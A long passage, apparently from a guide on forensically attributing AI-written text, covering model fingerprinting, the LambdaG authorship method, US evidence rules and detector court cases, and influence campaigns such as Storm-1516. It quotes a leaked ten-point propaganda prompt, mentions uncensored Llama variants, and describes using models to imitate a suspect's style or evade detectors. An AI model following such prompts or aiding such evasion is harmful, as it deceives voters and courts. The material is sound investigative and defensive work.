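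The same model can behave differently when different companies host it. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of hosts that claimed to offer the same model. In 10 of those pairs, the answers differed more than the answers from some pairs of different models. A host may have compressed the model to save money, updated it or swapped it for another. Further training can also hide a model's origins. Nvidia's Nemotron Super is based on Llama 3.3, but its answers were closer to Qwen's than to any Llama model's.

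Bruckner left out models that always reason before they answer, so the results may not apply to them. Questioning a suspected service may also alert its operator. And the answers can only help identify the model the service runs now, which may not be the one that produced the letter.

### Family, version or deployment

A report should state whether it attributes a text to a model family, a version or a deployment. A *family* is a group of related models, such as Claude. A *version* is one release, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. A *deployment* is a version as one company runs it, with its own instructions, settings and software.

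| Claim | What can support it |
| --- | --- |
| The text resembles one family more than the other candidates | Style, if tests on comparable texts included recent versions and likely imitators |
| A particular version wrote it | Provider records, or style if tests show that the closest alternatives are easy to separate |
| It came from a particular company's deployment | Provider records |

From wording alone, the evidence usually supports a claim about a family, and only relative to the candidates tested. That is often enough to decide which company to contact first. For the supplier's letter, a reasonable finding might read:

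> We used a classifier to compare the letter with text from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi models. The letter most resembles Claude's text. In our tests, the classifier gave that result for 95 percent of comparable letters by Claude, 3 percent of those by GPT or Gemini, and 60 percent of those by Kimi. The result therefore favours Claude strongly over GPT and Gemini but only slightly over Kimi. We cannot exclude a model that we did not test, and we have not identified the model's version, the company that hosted it or the person who used it.

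## Deciding whether a named person wrote the text, and saying so in court

Correctly attributing a text to Claude or Kimi does not identify the person who used the model. Investigators often already have a suspect and want to know whether that person wrote the text. Forensic linguists worked on such cases long before LLMs existed, but they could then assume that whoever wrote a text had chosen its words.

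Suppose the company's finance director receives an anonymous 600-word email threatening to set fire to the director's house. Suspicion falls on an employee the company dismissed in the spring. The company still has 50 long emails the employee wrote at work.

### What makes a person's writing recognisable

Linguists call one person's language habits an *idiolect*. Mikros explains the idea through a theory by the linguist Andrea Nini, who argues that people mostly reuse chunks of language stored in memory rather than building sentences word by word from rules. Each person has a different stock of chunks because each has heard and read different things. A combination of chunks may identify a writer, though a single chunk seldom does. In the Unabomber case, twelve items, including "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably", together linked the bomber's manifesto to Ted Kaczynski's other writing.

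Some experts look for such habits by close reading, while others count features with software and report error rates. Selznick illustrates close reading in *Forensic Linguistics* with a ransom note from the Lindbergh kidnapping. The note has "anyding" for "anything", "gut" for "good" and a capital letter on "Mony", all of which suggest a German speaker. If the kidnapper had used a chatbot to correct the English, the note would have lost these clues.

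### How LambdaG compares two grammars

LambdaG is a recent method for authorship verification that Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar as a behavioral biometric*, designed around this theory. "Grammar" here means a person's habits in putting words together. In outline, the method works as follows:

1. The software replaces words that reveal the topic with labels for their part of speech, such as "noun" or "verb".
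2. It trains a simple language model on the suspect's known texts, and others on texts by a reference population of comparable writers.
3. For each token in the disputed text, it compares the probability under the suspect's model with the probability under the reference models.
4. It adds up the logarithms of these ratios.

In symbols:

λG = sum of log [P(token | suspect's grammar) / P(token | population's grammar)]

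Suppose the threatening email contains the words "If you think that I", and the models give these invented probabilities:

| Token | Suspect's grammar | Population's grammar | Log of the ratio (base 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If | 1/32 | 1/32 | 0 |
| you | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| [verb] | 1/4 | 1/2 | −1 |
| that | 1/2 | 1/8 | +2 |
| I | 1/4 | 1/8 | +1 |

The total is +2, so the phrase is four times (2²) as probable under the suspect's grammar as under the population's. Most of the difference comes from "that", which many people leave out after "think".

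Nini and colleagues tested LambdaG on twelve datasets against seven other methods, several of them neural networks, and found that it performed better overall. Small changes in the reference population made little difference. The software can also highlight the phrases that contributed most to the score, which would help an expert explain the result to a jury.

An older and very successful alternative, the *impostors method*, checks whether the disputed text is consistently closer to the suspect's writing than to texts by other people. It repeats the comparison many times with random subsets of features, usually sequences of four characters. Nini and colleagues point out that such sequences can reflect topic as well as style. For example, "f th" occurs in both "if the" and "grief therapy", so two people who write about grief therapy may look like one author.

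The choice of comparison texts can determine the result. In a test that Nini and colleagues cite, the impostors method was 92 percent accurate on chat logs when the impostors' texts were also chat logs, 74 percent with blogs, and 54 percent, close to chance, with business emails or academic articles. They add that almost every method of this kind is less accurate when the genre changes. This is a problem for our case, because the former employee's known emails are about work and the disputed one is a threat.

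### From LambdaG to a likelihood ratio

λG looks like the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, but treating it as one can greatly exaggerate the evidence. If the threatening email repeated "If you think that I" five times, the raw calculation would multiply a ratio of 4 by itself five times and reach 1,024, although the repetition shows only one habit.

The usual remedy is to calibrate the scores with logistic regression, but collecting suitable texts of known authorship can take a long time. In July 2026, researchers proposed two methods, the square root correction and the hapax correction, that produce likelihood ratios from LambdaG without a calibration model. Both are meant to prevent exaggerated ratios when a text is long or repetitive. A hapax is a word that occurs only once in a text.

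The researchers compared the corrections with logistic regression on 15 collections of texts, at lengths from 100 to 9,500 tokens. The hapax correction did better in about 45 percent of the tests. When it did worse, the gap was more often under 5 percent than when logistic regression did worse. An examiner without suitable calibration texts therefore loses little accuracy by using it, but still needs some texts of known authorship to show a court that the method works on angry emails of about 600 words.

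### When a model may have helped or imitated the suspect

LambdaG compares the hypothesis that the suspect wrote the text with the hypothesis that some other member of the population did. LLMs make at least two other explanations more plausible. The suspect may have had a model draft or polish the email, which is likely to move the text away from their usual grammar and could produce a low score that clears a guilty person. Someone else may also have had a model imitate the suspect's old emails, which moves the text closer to the suspect's grammar and could produce a high score that implicates an innocent person.

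The evidence on how well LLMs imitate a person's style is fairly reassuring, but it concerns old models. Mikros reviews several experiments from 2025. In one, O'Sullivan measured how often creative texts used common words and found that people's texts and LLM imitations formed separate groups. Mikros also had GPT-4o imitate literary authors. The imitations of each author resembled one another but could still be told apart from that author's real work. Wang and colleagues tested something closer to forensic work and found that models struggled to reproduce ordinary people's styles from a few samples.

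Zaitsu and colleagues found that Japanese text from OpenAI's o1 was closer to human writing than text from the earlier GPT-4o. Both models are long out of date, so an examiner should assume that current ones imitate better until a test shows otherwise. An impostor can also fine-tune a model on the suspect's emails, or generate 50 versions and keep the one with the highest LambdaG score.

AI editing probably makes it harder to attribute a text to a person, and how much harder depends on what the model was asked to do. Mikros cites research showing that LLM text is more grammatically standard than human text, so a model asked to "improve" an email is likely to remove irregularities that would identify its author. A spelling check leaves most of the grammar alone. Perrone and Romano's results suggest that some human style survives even a complete rewrite, but not that enough survives to identify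 an individual.

The examiner can measure both effects using the former employee's own emails. For example, the examiner can have several current models polish half of them and see how far the emails' LambdaG scores fall, then give the models the other half and ask for threatening emails in the same style. If many of the imitations score as high as the former employee's real emails, a high score for the disputed email is weak evidence that the former employee wrote it.

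### Working through the threatening email

Suppose the examiner runs LambdaG and an AI detector on many test emails produced in four ways, and gets these invented results:

| How the email was produced | High LambdaG score, no AI flag | High score, AI flag | Low score, no AI flag | Low score, AI flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The suspect wrote it alone | 79% | 1% | 19% | 1% |
| The suspect wrote it and a model polished it | 15% | 25% | 15% | 45% |
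| Someone else had a model imitate the suspect | 5% | 20% | 10% | 65% |
| Someone else wrote it alone | 2% | 0.1% | 96.9% | 1% |

A high LambdaG score and no flag on the disputed email would be useful evidence against the suspect. This result is about 40 times as probable when the suspect wrote the email alone as when someone else wrote it, and about 16 times as probable as when an AI imitated the suspect.

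If the score is high and the detector flags the email, a model was probably involved. But this combination is only 1.25 times as probable if the suspect had a model polish the email as it is if someone else had a model imitate the suspect, so the two tests together provide almost no evidence about who was responsible.

A low score with a flag shows how much damage a missing hypothesis can do. Suppose the examiner considers it equally likely that a guilty suspect would write alone or use a model. The probability of this result if the suspect is guilty is then the average of 1 and 45 percent, or 23 percent. If the only alternative is that someone else wrote the email alone, the likelihood ratio is 23 to 1 against the suspect. If the alternatives also include AI imitation, with equal weight, their average is 33 percent and the ratio falls to 0.7, which slightly favours the suspect. (Someone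 else may also have had a model write the threat without imitating anybody, which would favour the suspect too.)

In such a case, evidence from outside the text is likely to matter more. An impostor needs samples of the suspect's writing, so investigators should find out who had access to the old emails. They should also look for drafts and prompts on the suspect's devices and ask the email provider for the account's login records.

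### The rules that apply in court

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The testimony must help the judge or jury and rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and the expert must have applied those methods reliably to the case. The party calling the expert has to show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. A linguist who relied on LambdaG or an AI detector would have to satisfy this rule.

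Rule 901 covers authentication, which means showing that an item is what the party offering it claims. The standard is lower, requiring only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to reach that conclusion. To introduce the threatening email as the suspect's, prosecutors could combine login records with details that only the suspect knew. They would not have to show that the suspect wrote every word without AI.

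Rule 702 does not clearly apply when a witness who isn't an expert presents a program's output. A manager might tell a jury, for example, that a website rated the email "98% AI". Proposed Rule 707, which is not in force, would apply the same reliability requirements to the output. The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported in May that it had declined to advance the rule after mixed public comments and had revised it for further study. The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced its result, and would require notice to the other side.

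Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin would instead close the gap by treating a statement by an AI system as hearsay, like a person's out-of-court statement, according to the abstract of his article in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). Some AI output would still be admissible under the exceptions to the hearsay rule. The committee considers the present hearsay rule a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

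The committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) for suspected deepfakes, including fabricated text, but has not proposed adopting it. Anyone who claimed that AI had fabricated an item would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The suspect could not meet the first requirement merely by claiming that someone had used AI to fake the email. The committee cites a 2019 appeal court ruling that a judge had properly stopped a defendant from demonstrating how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the case.

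A detector's flag should seldom be enough for this purpose either, since detectors may also flag a genuine email that its sender polished with a chatbot. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists eight kinds of evidence that the committee's reporter has suggested, such as inconsistent timestamps, gaps in the chain of custody and a missing original file. By Brinsa's count, at most two concern what a person can see or hear in the item itself.

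The committee sees little urgency. Of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey, 15 reported that someone had challenged evidence as a deepfake. But according to Brinsa, the question covered photographs, video and audio, so the survey did not measure how often people dispute the origin of a text.

Outside the United States, the tests are less formulaic. In England and Wales, the Criminal Practice Directions tell judges to consider, among other things, the quality of an expert's data and whether the opinion properly accounts for the uncertainty in any test. In much of continental Europe, the court appoints the expert and decides freely how to weigh the report. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes recommends that experts express their findings as likelihood ratios, a format that LambdaG fits better than a detector's raw percentage does. In Canada, *Ontario to formalize civil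 procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes.

### An AI detector under the Daubert factors

To decide whether an expert's method is reliable, US federal judges usually start from five factors that the Supreme Court set out in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). They may adapt the list to the case, and a method need not satisfy every factor.

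The first factor is whether anyone can test the method and has done so. AI detectors do well on this factor because anyone can run them on texts of known origin. This includes proprietary detectors, since the tester needs only their output. But the tests have to cover the version used in the case. Once a company retires a version, as Pangram did with 3.3.2 in September, the other side may be unable to repeat the result.

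Open methods such as Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars have an advantage on peer review and publication. Outside researchers have published tests of how well GPTZero and Pangram perform, but nobody outside the companies can review the full training data or find out which features led to a particular score.

Experts are most likely to mislead a court when they state a method's known error rate, because a rate measured on web pages may not hold for threatening emails. Advertised figures can also be wrong. According to GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026), the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Workado, whose detector was advertised as 98 percent accurate but scored about 53 percent in testing.

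Detectors are weakest on the fourth factor, standards that control how people use the method. *86% fake* (Zotovic, Pusey and Ramkissoon, 2026) notes that AI-detection tools have no universally accepted standards and many give a probability without accounting for other explanations. For text, there is no common rule for the minimum length, the threshold or the wording of a finding. An examiner can partly make up for this by writing down a protocol before seeing the score.

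The last factor is general acceptance among the relevant experts. Researchers broadly accept that the best detectors can separate human from machine text under test conditions. They agree much less on whether a detector's score is enough to accuse somebody. Michigan State University, for example, tells staff that detector results should never be the only basis for a finding, according to GradPilot.

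A proprietary detector may be admissible even if its workings are secret. Under the committee's note to draft Rule 707, judges should reject most systems that nobody can explain, but an expert can overcome the problem by describing how the system was trained and showing a low error rate in validation studies. Other factors in the note are whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system, whether someone can reproduce the output, and whether the tests were done under conditions similar to those of the case. A commercial detector could meet these conditions if its maker kept old versions available and let the defence run its own texts through them. The note has no legal force, but it is a sensible checklist for examiners now.

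LambdaG does better on explanation and repeatability, but courts may still exclude it. Selznick finds that US courts have sometimes applied the Daubert factors to linguists who identify authors and sometimes not, regardless of the kind of method used. Selznick would apply the factors to computational methods but prefers the more flexible approach of *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) for close reading. That decision extended judges' duty to check reliability to experts whose knowledge comes from experience.

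### What courts have done with detector scores

The clearest recent ruling concerns a student essay. Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, received a zero after Turnitin's detector gave his essay an "AI-generated score of 100%". Newby denied using AI, and his parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which rated it human-written. The university upheld the finding and sent him to a plagiarism workshop.

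In January 2026 the Nassau County Supreme Court, a New York trial court, annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear Newby's record (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, 2026). The judge objected that a later email from the professor had undermined the accusation, that Newby had no adviser, and that the same official decided the case and handled the appeal. The university had also ignored the results from the other two detectors.

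The court reviewed whether the university had acted rationally and followed its own rules. The judge did not decide whether Turnitin's detector was reliable, or ask how often the two other detectors miss machine text, which would determine how much weight their "human" results deserved. The decision is therefore a warning to investigators who ignore contrary evidence, but not a precedent on Daubert.

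Other students have lost. GradPilot, which sells writing help to students, reports that the University of Minnesota expelled the doctoral student Haishan Yang after GPTZero flagged Yang's exam and several professors judged that Yang had used AI. The state's Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion in February 2026. In a case against Yale, also involving GPTZero, a judge refused to pause a student's suspension while the lawsuit continues. No court in the six lawsuits GradPilot lists has ruled on whether a detector is accurate enough to use as evidence.

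*Magistrate Judge* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a federal magistrate judge in Florida rejected a translated text message that could not be authenticated because the translator had relied on AI and had also sent the original message. An examiner who has a chatbot translate a threatening email before analysing it could face a similar objection.

### Should courts admit detector evidence?

Supporters of admitting detector results can argue that jurors would otherwise rely on their own impressions, which are worse. US evidence rules assume people can tell genuine from synthetic material well enough for trials to work, according to the article discussed in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). Most people can't do this with text. A tested detector at least gives the other side a measured error rate to challenge. Excluding detector results could also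 hurt defendants. If someone had a model imitate the former employee, a flag on the email might be the defence's best evidence.

Judges can exclude relevant evidence under Rule 403 if the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. The argument for excluding a detector's score is that jurors may take "98% AI" as a probability of guilt, and a lawyer may struggle to correct them when nobody can explain how the program produced the score. The suspect or an impostor may also have run the email through a tool that defeats detectors.

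The stronger position is to admit detector evidence only through an expert who has tested the same version of the detector on comparable texts, reports a likelihood ratio with its uncertainty, and includes AI help and AI imitation among the hypotheses. This would exclude a screenshot from a witness who pasted the email into a website. Even good detector evidence may be irrelevant. If both sides accept that a model polished the threatening email and disagree only about who asked it to, a detector result will not help the jury, and the judge has good reason to exclude it.

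## Investigating an influence campaign

Investigators can often establish machine involvement more easily in an influence campaign than in a single threatening email, because a campaign leaves thousands of texts to compare, as well as the websites and accounts that published them. Showing that the texts belong to one covert effort is harder, and finding out who runs it is harder still.

### The Storm-1516 websites

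Storm-1516 is a pro-Russian operation that spreads invented or distorted news, largely through a network of imitation news sites called CopyCop. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, and Insikt Group, the research arm of the security company Recorded Future, exposed its French sites in 2025. Icard and colleagues gathered the 2,646 articles they could still reach, from 84 sites, into a public collection called PROPAGIA. Four of the researchers work for the publisher of *Ouest-France*, a newspaper the operation had impersonated. The publisher also supplied the human-written articles for comparison.

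The propaganda articles averaged about 250 tokens, so a detector's result for any single article would be uncertain. The researchers looked for evidence in the whole collection.

The researchers first compared the content of the propaganda with that of similar press articles, which they found by converting every text into an embedding and picking those closest to the propaganda. The match was rough, and several topics contained mostly propaganda or mostly press articles. On average, 11 percent of the sentences in a propaganda article contained a quotation, compared with 32 percent in a press article. In 19 of 20 topics, the propaganda also scored lower on a measure of names, dates and figures relative to opinion words. One propaganda article blamed Emmanuel Macron's government for ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles and thereby worsening an economic crisis.

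None of this shows that a machine wrote the articles, because human propagandists also quote little and complain a lot. Icard and colleagues acknowledge that the number of sources also differs (12 for the press, 84 for the propaganda), which makes it even harder to separate the effects of purpose from those of authorship.

Prompt leaks are much better evidence. The search found them in 238 articles, about 9 percent of the collection, on 50 of the 84 sites. The model commented on its task in 115 articles, claimed an identity (such as an expert with over 30 years of experience) in 81, and left stray English in 42. Most of the invented experts were on one website, so they are little help in judging the rest of the network.

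One article, about Jeffrey Epstein's associate Ghislaine Maxwell, opened with a checklist in which the model reported on ten instructions:

1. Extract the article from the source.
2. Rewrite it in French.
3. Make it different, but keep the substance and the people.
4. Mention no other media.
5. Condemn Macron.
6. Condemn Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president.
7. Condemn Ukraine's military leadership.
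8. Focus on France's economic problems, if the source mentions them.
9. Write positively about Vladimir Putin.
10. Bring in nobody whom the source does not mention.

This is direct evidence that a model wrote the article, and it reveals what the operator wanted, which analysts otherwise have to guess from the published text. The list also contains leads, because the model's account of following the fourth instruction includes the names of outlets it had removed. An investigator could look for the source material in those outlets, which include *Le Point* and Britannica. But the list does not identify the operator, since anybody who favours Putin could have written it. The link to Storm-1516 comes from VIGINUM and Insikt Group.

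Icard and colleagues go further and argue that the operators applied a fixed set of instructions across the collection. The full set comes from a single article, but the other articles have the features that those instructions should produce. For example, an instruction to leave out other media would reduce quotations, and instructions to condemn people would add opinion words. The argument is plausible, although a human editor with the same politics would produce similar articles. The researchers did not test whether the articles praise Putin or avoid adding new people.

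After excluding duplicates, the researchers found that nearly 10 percent of the propaganda articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5 percent of the press articles. This overlap is good evidence that the same operation produced the articles, and an investigator could use it to connect sites whose owners are unknown. It is weaker evidence that a machine wrote them, because people who run websites also copy and paste.

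### Llama or Mistral?

Insikt Group had concluded that the operators ran Llama 3 models on their own hardware, and named three likely candidates: Llama 3.1 8B and two modified versions of Llama 3, Dolphin and Lexi, that no longer refuse requests. To check this, Icard and colleagues used the rewriting test RAIDAR. If one of the three models had written the propaganda, it should change the propaganda less than the press articles when rewriting both.

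All three did, but so did Mistral and Zephyr, a model based on Mistral. The researchers had included these two for comparison because nobody suspected them. The gap was widest for Mistral.

The operators may have used Mistral as well as Llama, or the two families may write so similarly that each changes little of the other's text, in which case the test cannot tell them apart. Icard and colleagues allow for both possibilities. An examiner could investigate by having every candidate model write a few hundred articles from the ten instructions and running the same test on them. If Mistral showed the widest gap on articles that Llama had written, its gap on the propaganda would not be evidence that the operators used Mistral.

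The effect was also small. Whether an article came from the propaganda or the press explained only about 2 percent of the variation in its average score, so the test provides almost no evidence about a single article. Part of the effect may come from the type of writing, because a model may edit vague opinion less than reporting full of names and quotations, whoever wrote it. The test is modest evidence that machines wrote the collection, but the evidence for Llama in particular still comes mainly from Insikt Group's investigation.

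### Pooling weak evidence from many posts

Most social media posts are even shorter than these articles, and readers are poor at telling whether AI wrote them. SMC España's *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026) describes a study in which 1,122 people tried to tell real posts about the 2024 US presidential debate from AI-generated ones. They identified the AI posts correctly in 58.6 percent of comparisons. They also tended to attribute negative posts to people, which would help a campaign whose instructions are mostly to condemn someone.

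Investigators used to find campaigns by looking for accounts that posted nearly the same words. Grimme, Pohl and colleagues warned in *Lost in Transformation* that simple similarity measures can no longer find these campaigns once an LLM rewords the messages. Investigators could instead run a detector on every message and look for patterns in which messages it flags, accepting that many of the individual results will be wrong.

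Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, tested this approach in four steps:

1. GPT wrote artificial messages, which Grimme inserted into real streams of posts. The correct answer for each of these messages was therefore known.
2. Grimme compared several detectors that judge one message at a time. The best was a classifier based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019.
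3. The method combined the detector's results by user, by period and by topic.
4. Grimme applied it to synthetic campaigns, and then to real posts from the 2024 US presidential election.

An invented example shows how combining results across an account's posts can turn a weak detector into a strong one, as the theory about multiple samples predicts. Suppose a detector flags 30 percent of machine-written posts and 5 percent of human-written ones, so a flag is only six times as likely on a machine-written post as on a human-written one. Each account has 40 posts, and an analyst marks any account with at least 10 flagged posts. If the detector's errors are independent, this rule marks 80 percent of accounts whose posts are all machine-written, but only about 2 in 100,000 of those whose posts are all human-written.

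However, the rule finds accounts that post machine-written text, and many of those belong to ordinary people. Suppose 20 percent of ordinary users use a model to write all their posts. The rule then marks 16 percent of ordinary accounts, so it is only five times as likely to mark an account in an automated campaign as an ordinary one. Collecting more posts from each account cannot raise that ratio, because even a perfect detector would mark every campaign account and 20 percent of the others.

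Grouping posts by time and topic can help an investigator spot a campaign. Suppose a new rumour about a candidate attracts 200 posts in six hours. If 20 percent of ordinary posts are machine-written, the detector should flag about 10 percent of posts, or 20 of the 200. If it flags 44, that is almost six standard deviations above the expected number and implies that about 68 percent of the posts are machine-written. The investigator should then find out when the accounts were created, what else they post about, and whether they usually act together.

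This kind of search also produces false alarms. With 50 topics and 28 six-hour periods in a week, there are 1,400 combinations to check. If each has a 1 percent chance of looking suspicious by accident, the search will produce about 14 alarms a week even when there is no campaign. Investigators can guard against this by checking whether the pattern continues in posts that did not contribute to the alarm.

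In Grimme's synthetic test, the method recovered clear campaign patterns. In the election data, it found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity across users, periods and emerging topics. The synthetic result is more convincing, because nobody has a list of the real covert campaigns to check the election result against.

By then, more ordinary people and legitimate campaigns were also writing with AI. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) used Pangram to estimate how much AI-generated content US campaigns publish, and compared periods, states and types of candidate. Its researchers did not try to classify individual documents with certainty or to establish why campaigns use AI. The same caution applies to the election result, since a campaign's own staff and volunteers may use a model to write similar posts on the same day. Researchers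 at the Weizenbaum Institute note that network analysis can find accounts that repeatedly share similar content at the same time, but that this does not prove an intent to manipulate.

A realistic test should also include accounts that try to look normal. *TeleTwin* added invented campaigns to real data from the messaging service Telegram. Each fake channel borrowed the title, description and style of an existing one. It published ten ordinary posts a day about real headlines and promoted the campaign's message at only four times each day. Combining results by topic is harder here because the ordinary posts hide the few that promote the campaign.

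*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* gives a reason to expect that astroturfing campaigns, which fake a grassroots movement, will remain detectable. People paid to post do not care about the cause, so they put little effort into giving each account its own personality or varying its behaviour, and their employers usually lack the resources to make them try harder. AI weakens this argument because a program can maintain a thousand distinct characters. But any campaign still has to push its message at useful times, so patterns of timing and topic will probably remain detectable for longer than repeated wording.

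Investigators can also ignore authorship and search for known stories. In *LLM-based Detection of Manipulative Political Narratives* (2026), experts described documented campaigns, including Storm-1516, and Gemini turned the descriptions into a prompt for filtering posts. A model given this prompt is meant to keep posts that match a known campaign and discard legitimate criticism. The software then groups the remaining posts by theme. This method can find propaganda that people wrote by hand, but it may also flag sincere people who repeat a campaign's claims, and it is likely to miss a campaign with a new story.

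### Campaigns that a text detector would miss

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns that relied much less on machine-written text than the Storm-1516 sites did. The company called the Russian campaign "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines".

Dark Clark mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that its operators ran a fake research organisation called the Social Research Center. The center claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and recruited local researchers, apparently without telling them about its Russian connections. Much of what it published seems to have been these recruits' original work.

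The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A perfect text detector would therefore have correctly labelled much of the center's output human-written, but anyone who took that label as a sign that the center was genuine would have been misled.

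The model did write some of the material, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. A detector might have flagged the documents if they were long enough and nobody had rewritten them. But a real official might also use ChatGPT to draft a document, so it would be more useful to ask the supposed source whether the document was genuine.

About six weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had described a similar pattern. It reported that OpenAI had banned accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, which described itself as an expert community based in Israel. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* adds that 34 of 36 sampled articles on the institute's website were copied from elsewhere online. One was a Cambridge University Press text about Pakistan, wrongly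 credited to a professor at Nottingham. The operators had not used OpenAI's models to write the website's content. Searching for a few sentences from each article would expose this kind of fraud, whereas an AI detector would probably classify the articles as human-written.

Bogus Bylines is a harder case for a detector because people and a model both worked on the articles. The operators invented seven Western journalists and used their names to pitch articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to online publications. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and help write the pitches. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names at about a dozen outlets, from July 2025 to October 2026. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The campaign published more after the two countries went to war in 2026, according to The Straits Times'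 *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

A detector might well have flagged these pitches, but a flag would not have shown that the journalist was fake, because plenty of real freelancers polish their work with a chatbot, especially if they write in a second language. To find out whether the journalist existed, the editor could have asked for a video call, proof of identity and the names of previous editors.

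### From accounts to operators

OpenAI could use its own account records to investigate both campaigns. Both groups connected through VPNs, which hide a user's real internet address, so the visible addresses could have pointed to the wrong country. The Russian operators mostly wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, and the Iranian ones mostly in Persian. Language is weak evidence on its own, because millions of Russian speakers live outside Russia and an impostor could use a translator.

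The internal reports were much more informative. An employee who describes recent work to a superior may reveal which websites, false identities and stories belong together, and that somebody is giving orders. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that these updates provided information about campaigns not previously attributed to Russia. A rival government could in theory fake such reports to frame Russia, but it would have to keep faking them in private accounts without knowing whether anyone would ever read them.

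The reports are less reliable about results, since their writers presumably wanted to impress their superior. Investigators have to compare the claimed results with what happened in public. Antoniuk reports that some of the fake material circulated online and at least some false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

OpenAI also used evidence from outside ChatGPT. It concluded that the Russian operators appeared to control the Social Research Center through a fake person called Mia Clark. For the Iranian campaign, it matched the false names to published articles, connecting private accounts to material that outsiders can check.

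Neither investigation publicly identified an individual operator. OpenAI did not attribute Dark Clark to a specific group, but it reported signs of a link to an organisation called Politology or La Compania. Earlier reporting had described that organisation as a successor to the influence operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Wagner mercenary group. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) adds that the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, has reportedly taken control of the network.

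Confidence falls with each of these steps. If an analyst were 80 percent sure that the operators belonged to La Compania, and 90 percent sure that the SVR controlled it, the analyst could be only 72 percent sure by that route that the operators answered to the SVR. A report should state each link separately, with its evidence, because a finding that Russian accounts ran this center does not establish that Russian intelligence ran it.

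AI companies can sometimes extend an attribution by sharing what they know. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes how a report by Anthropic allowed OpenAI to link the operator of a campaign Anthropic had exposed to "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had stopped the year before. Neither company could have made this link from its own records alone, because the operator had moved from one company's models to the other's.

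Provider records are of little use against operators who run their own models, as those behind Storm-1516 apparently did. In such cases, investigators must start from what the campaign published. They can look for sites that share sentences, page templates, hosting or registration details, and they can ask a hosting company or the police to trace the payments. An editor who received a pitch from a fake journalist should keep the original email, because its headers may connect it to pitches that other outlets received. People who worked for a front organisation in good faith may be the best witnesses, since they know who hired them and how they were paid.

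### Do these campaigns change opinion?

Whether detection is worth funding depends partly on whether influence campaigns work. DiResta (2026) accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers their effect on public opinion an open question.

Writing was never the hardest part of an influence campaign. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said that AI did not solve the main problem, which is getting content in front of people in a way that seems credible (Michigan Public, 2024). Several later cases fit this view. The Iranian operators' social media comments attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no evidence that a Chinese campaign against new US data centres had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. OpenAI has an interest in finding that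 misuse of its products does little harm, but outsiders can check some of its findings by counting public reactions.

The two campaigns that OpenAI exposed in October spread further by using real people and real outlets. OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category 5 on a six-level impact scale, making it the first operation at that level that the company has disrupted. The fact-checks and official denials show that journalists and officials noticed the false claims, but not how many voters believed them.

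To measure whether a false story changed people's beliefs, researchers would have to survey people before and after it spread, and compare those who saw it with similar people who did not. Investigators usually learn of a campaign too late to run the first survey. Counts of views and shares are a poor substitute, because many people who share a claim may have already agreed with it.

Even a small effect could matter in a close election. If a false story reaches 5 percent of a million voters and makes 1 in 100 of them switch candidates, those 500 switches would change the margin between two candidates by at most 1,000 votes.

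If the effects are uncertain, it makes sense to spend first on methods that would expose the campaigns with the widest reach. Dark Clark used a front organisation with real staff, and Bogus Bylines placed its articles in established outlets. A more accurate text detector would have done little against either. It would probably be better to fund people to trace accounts, AI companies and platforms to share their findings, and editors to check who their contributors are. Text detection is a better investment against operations like Storm-1516, which publish machine-written articles in bulk, because investigators can use it to decide which sites to examine first.

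## Defending against phishing and impersonation

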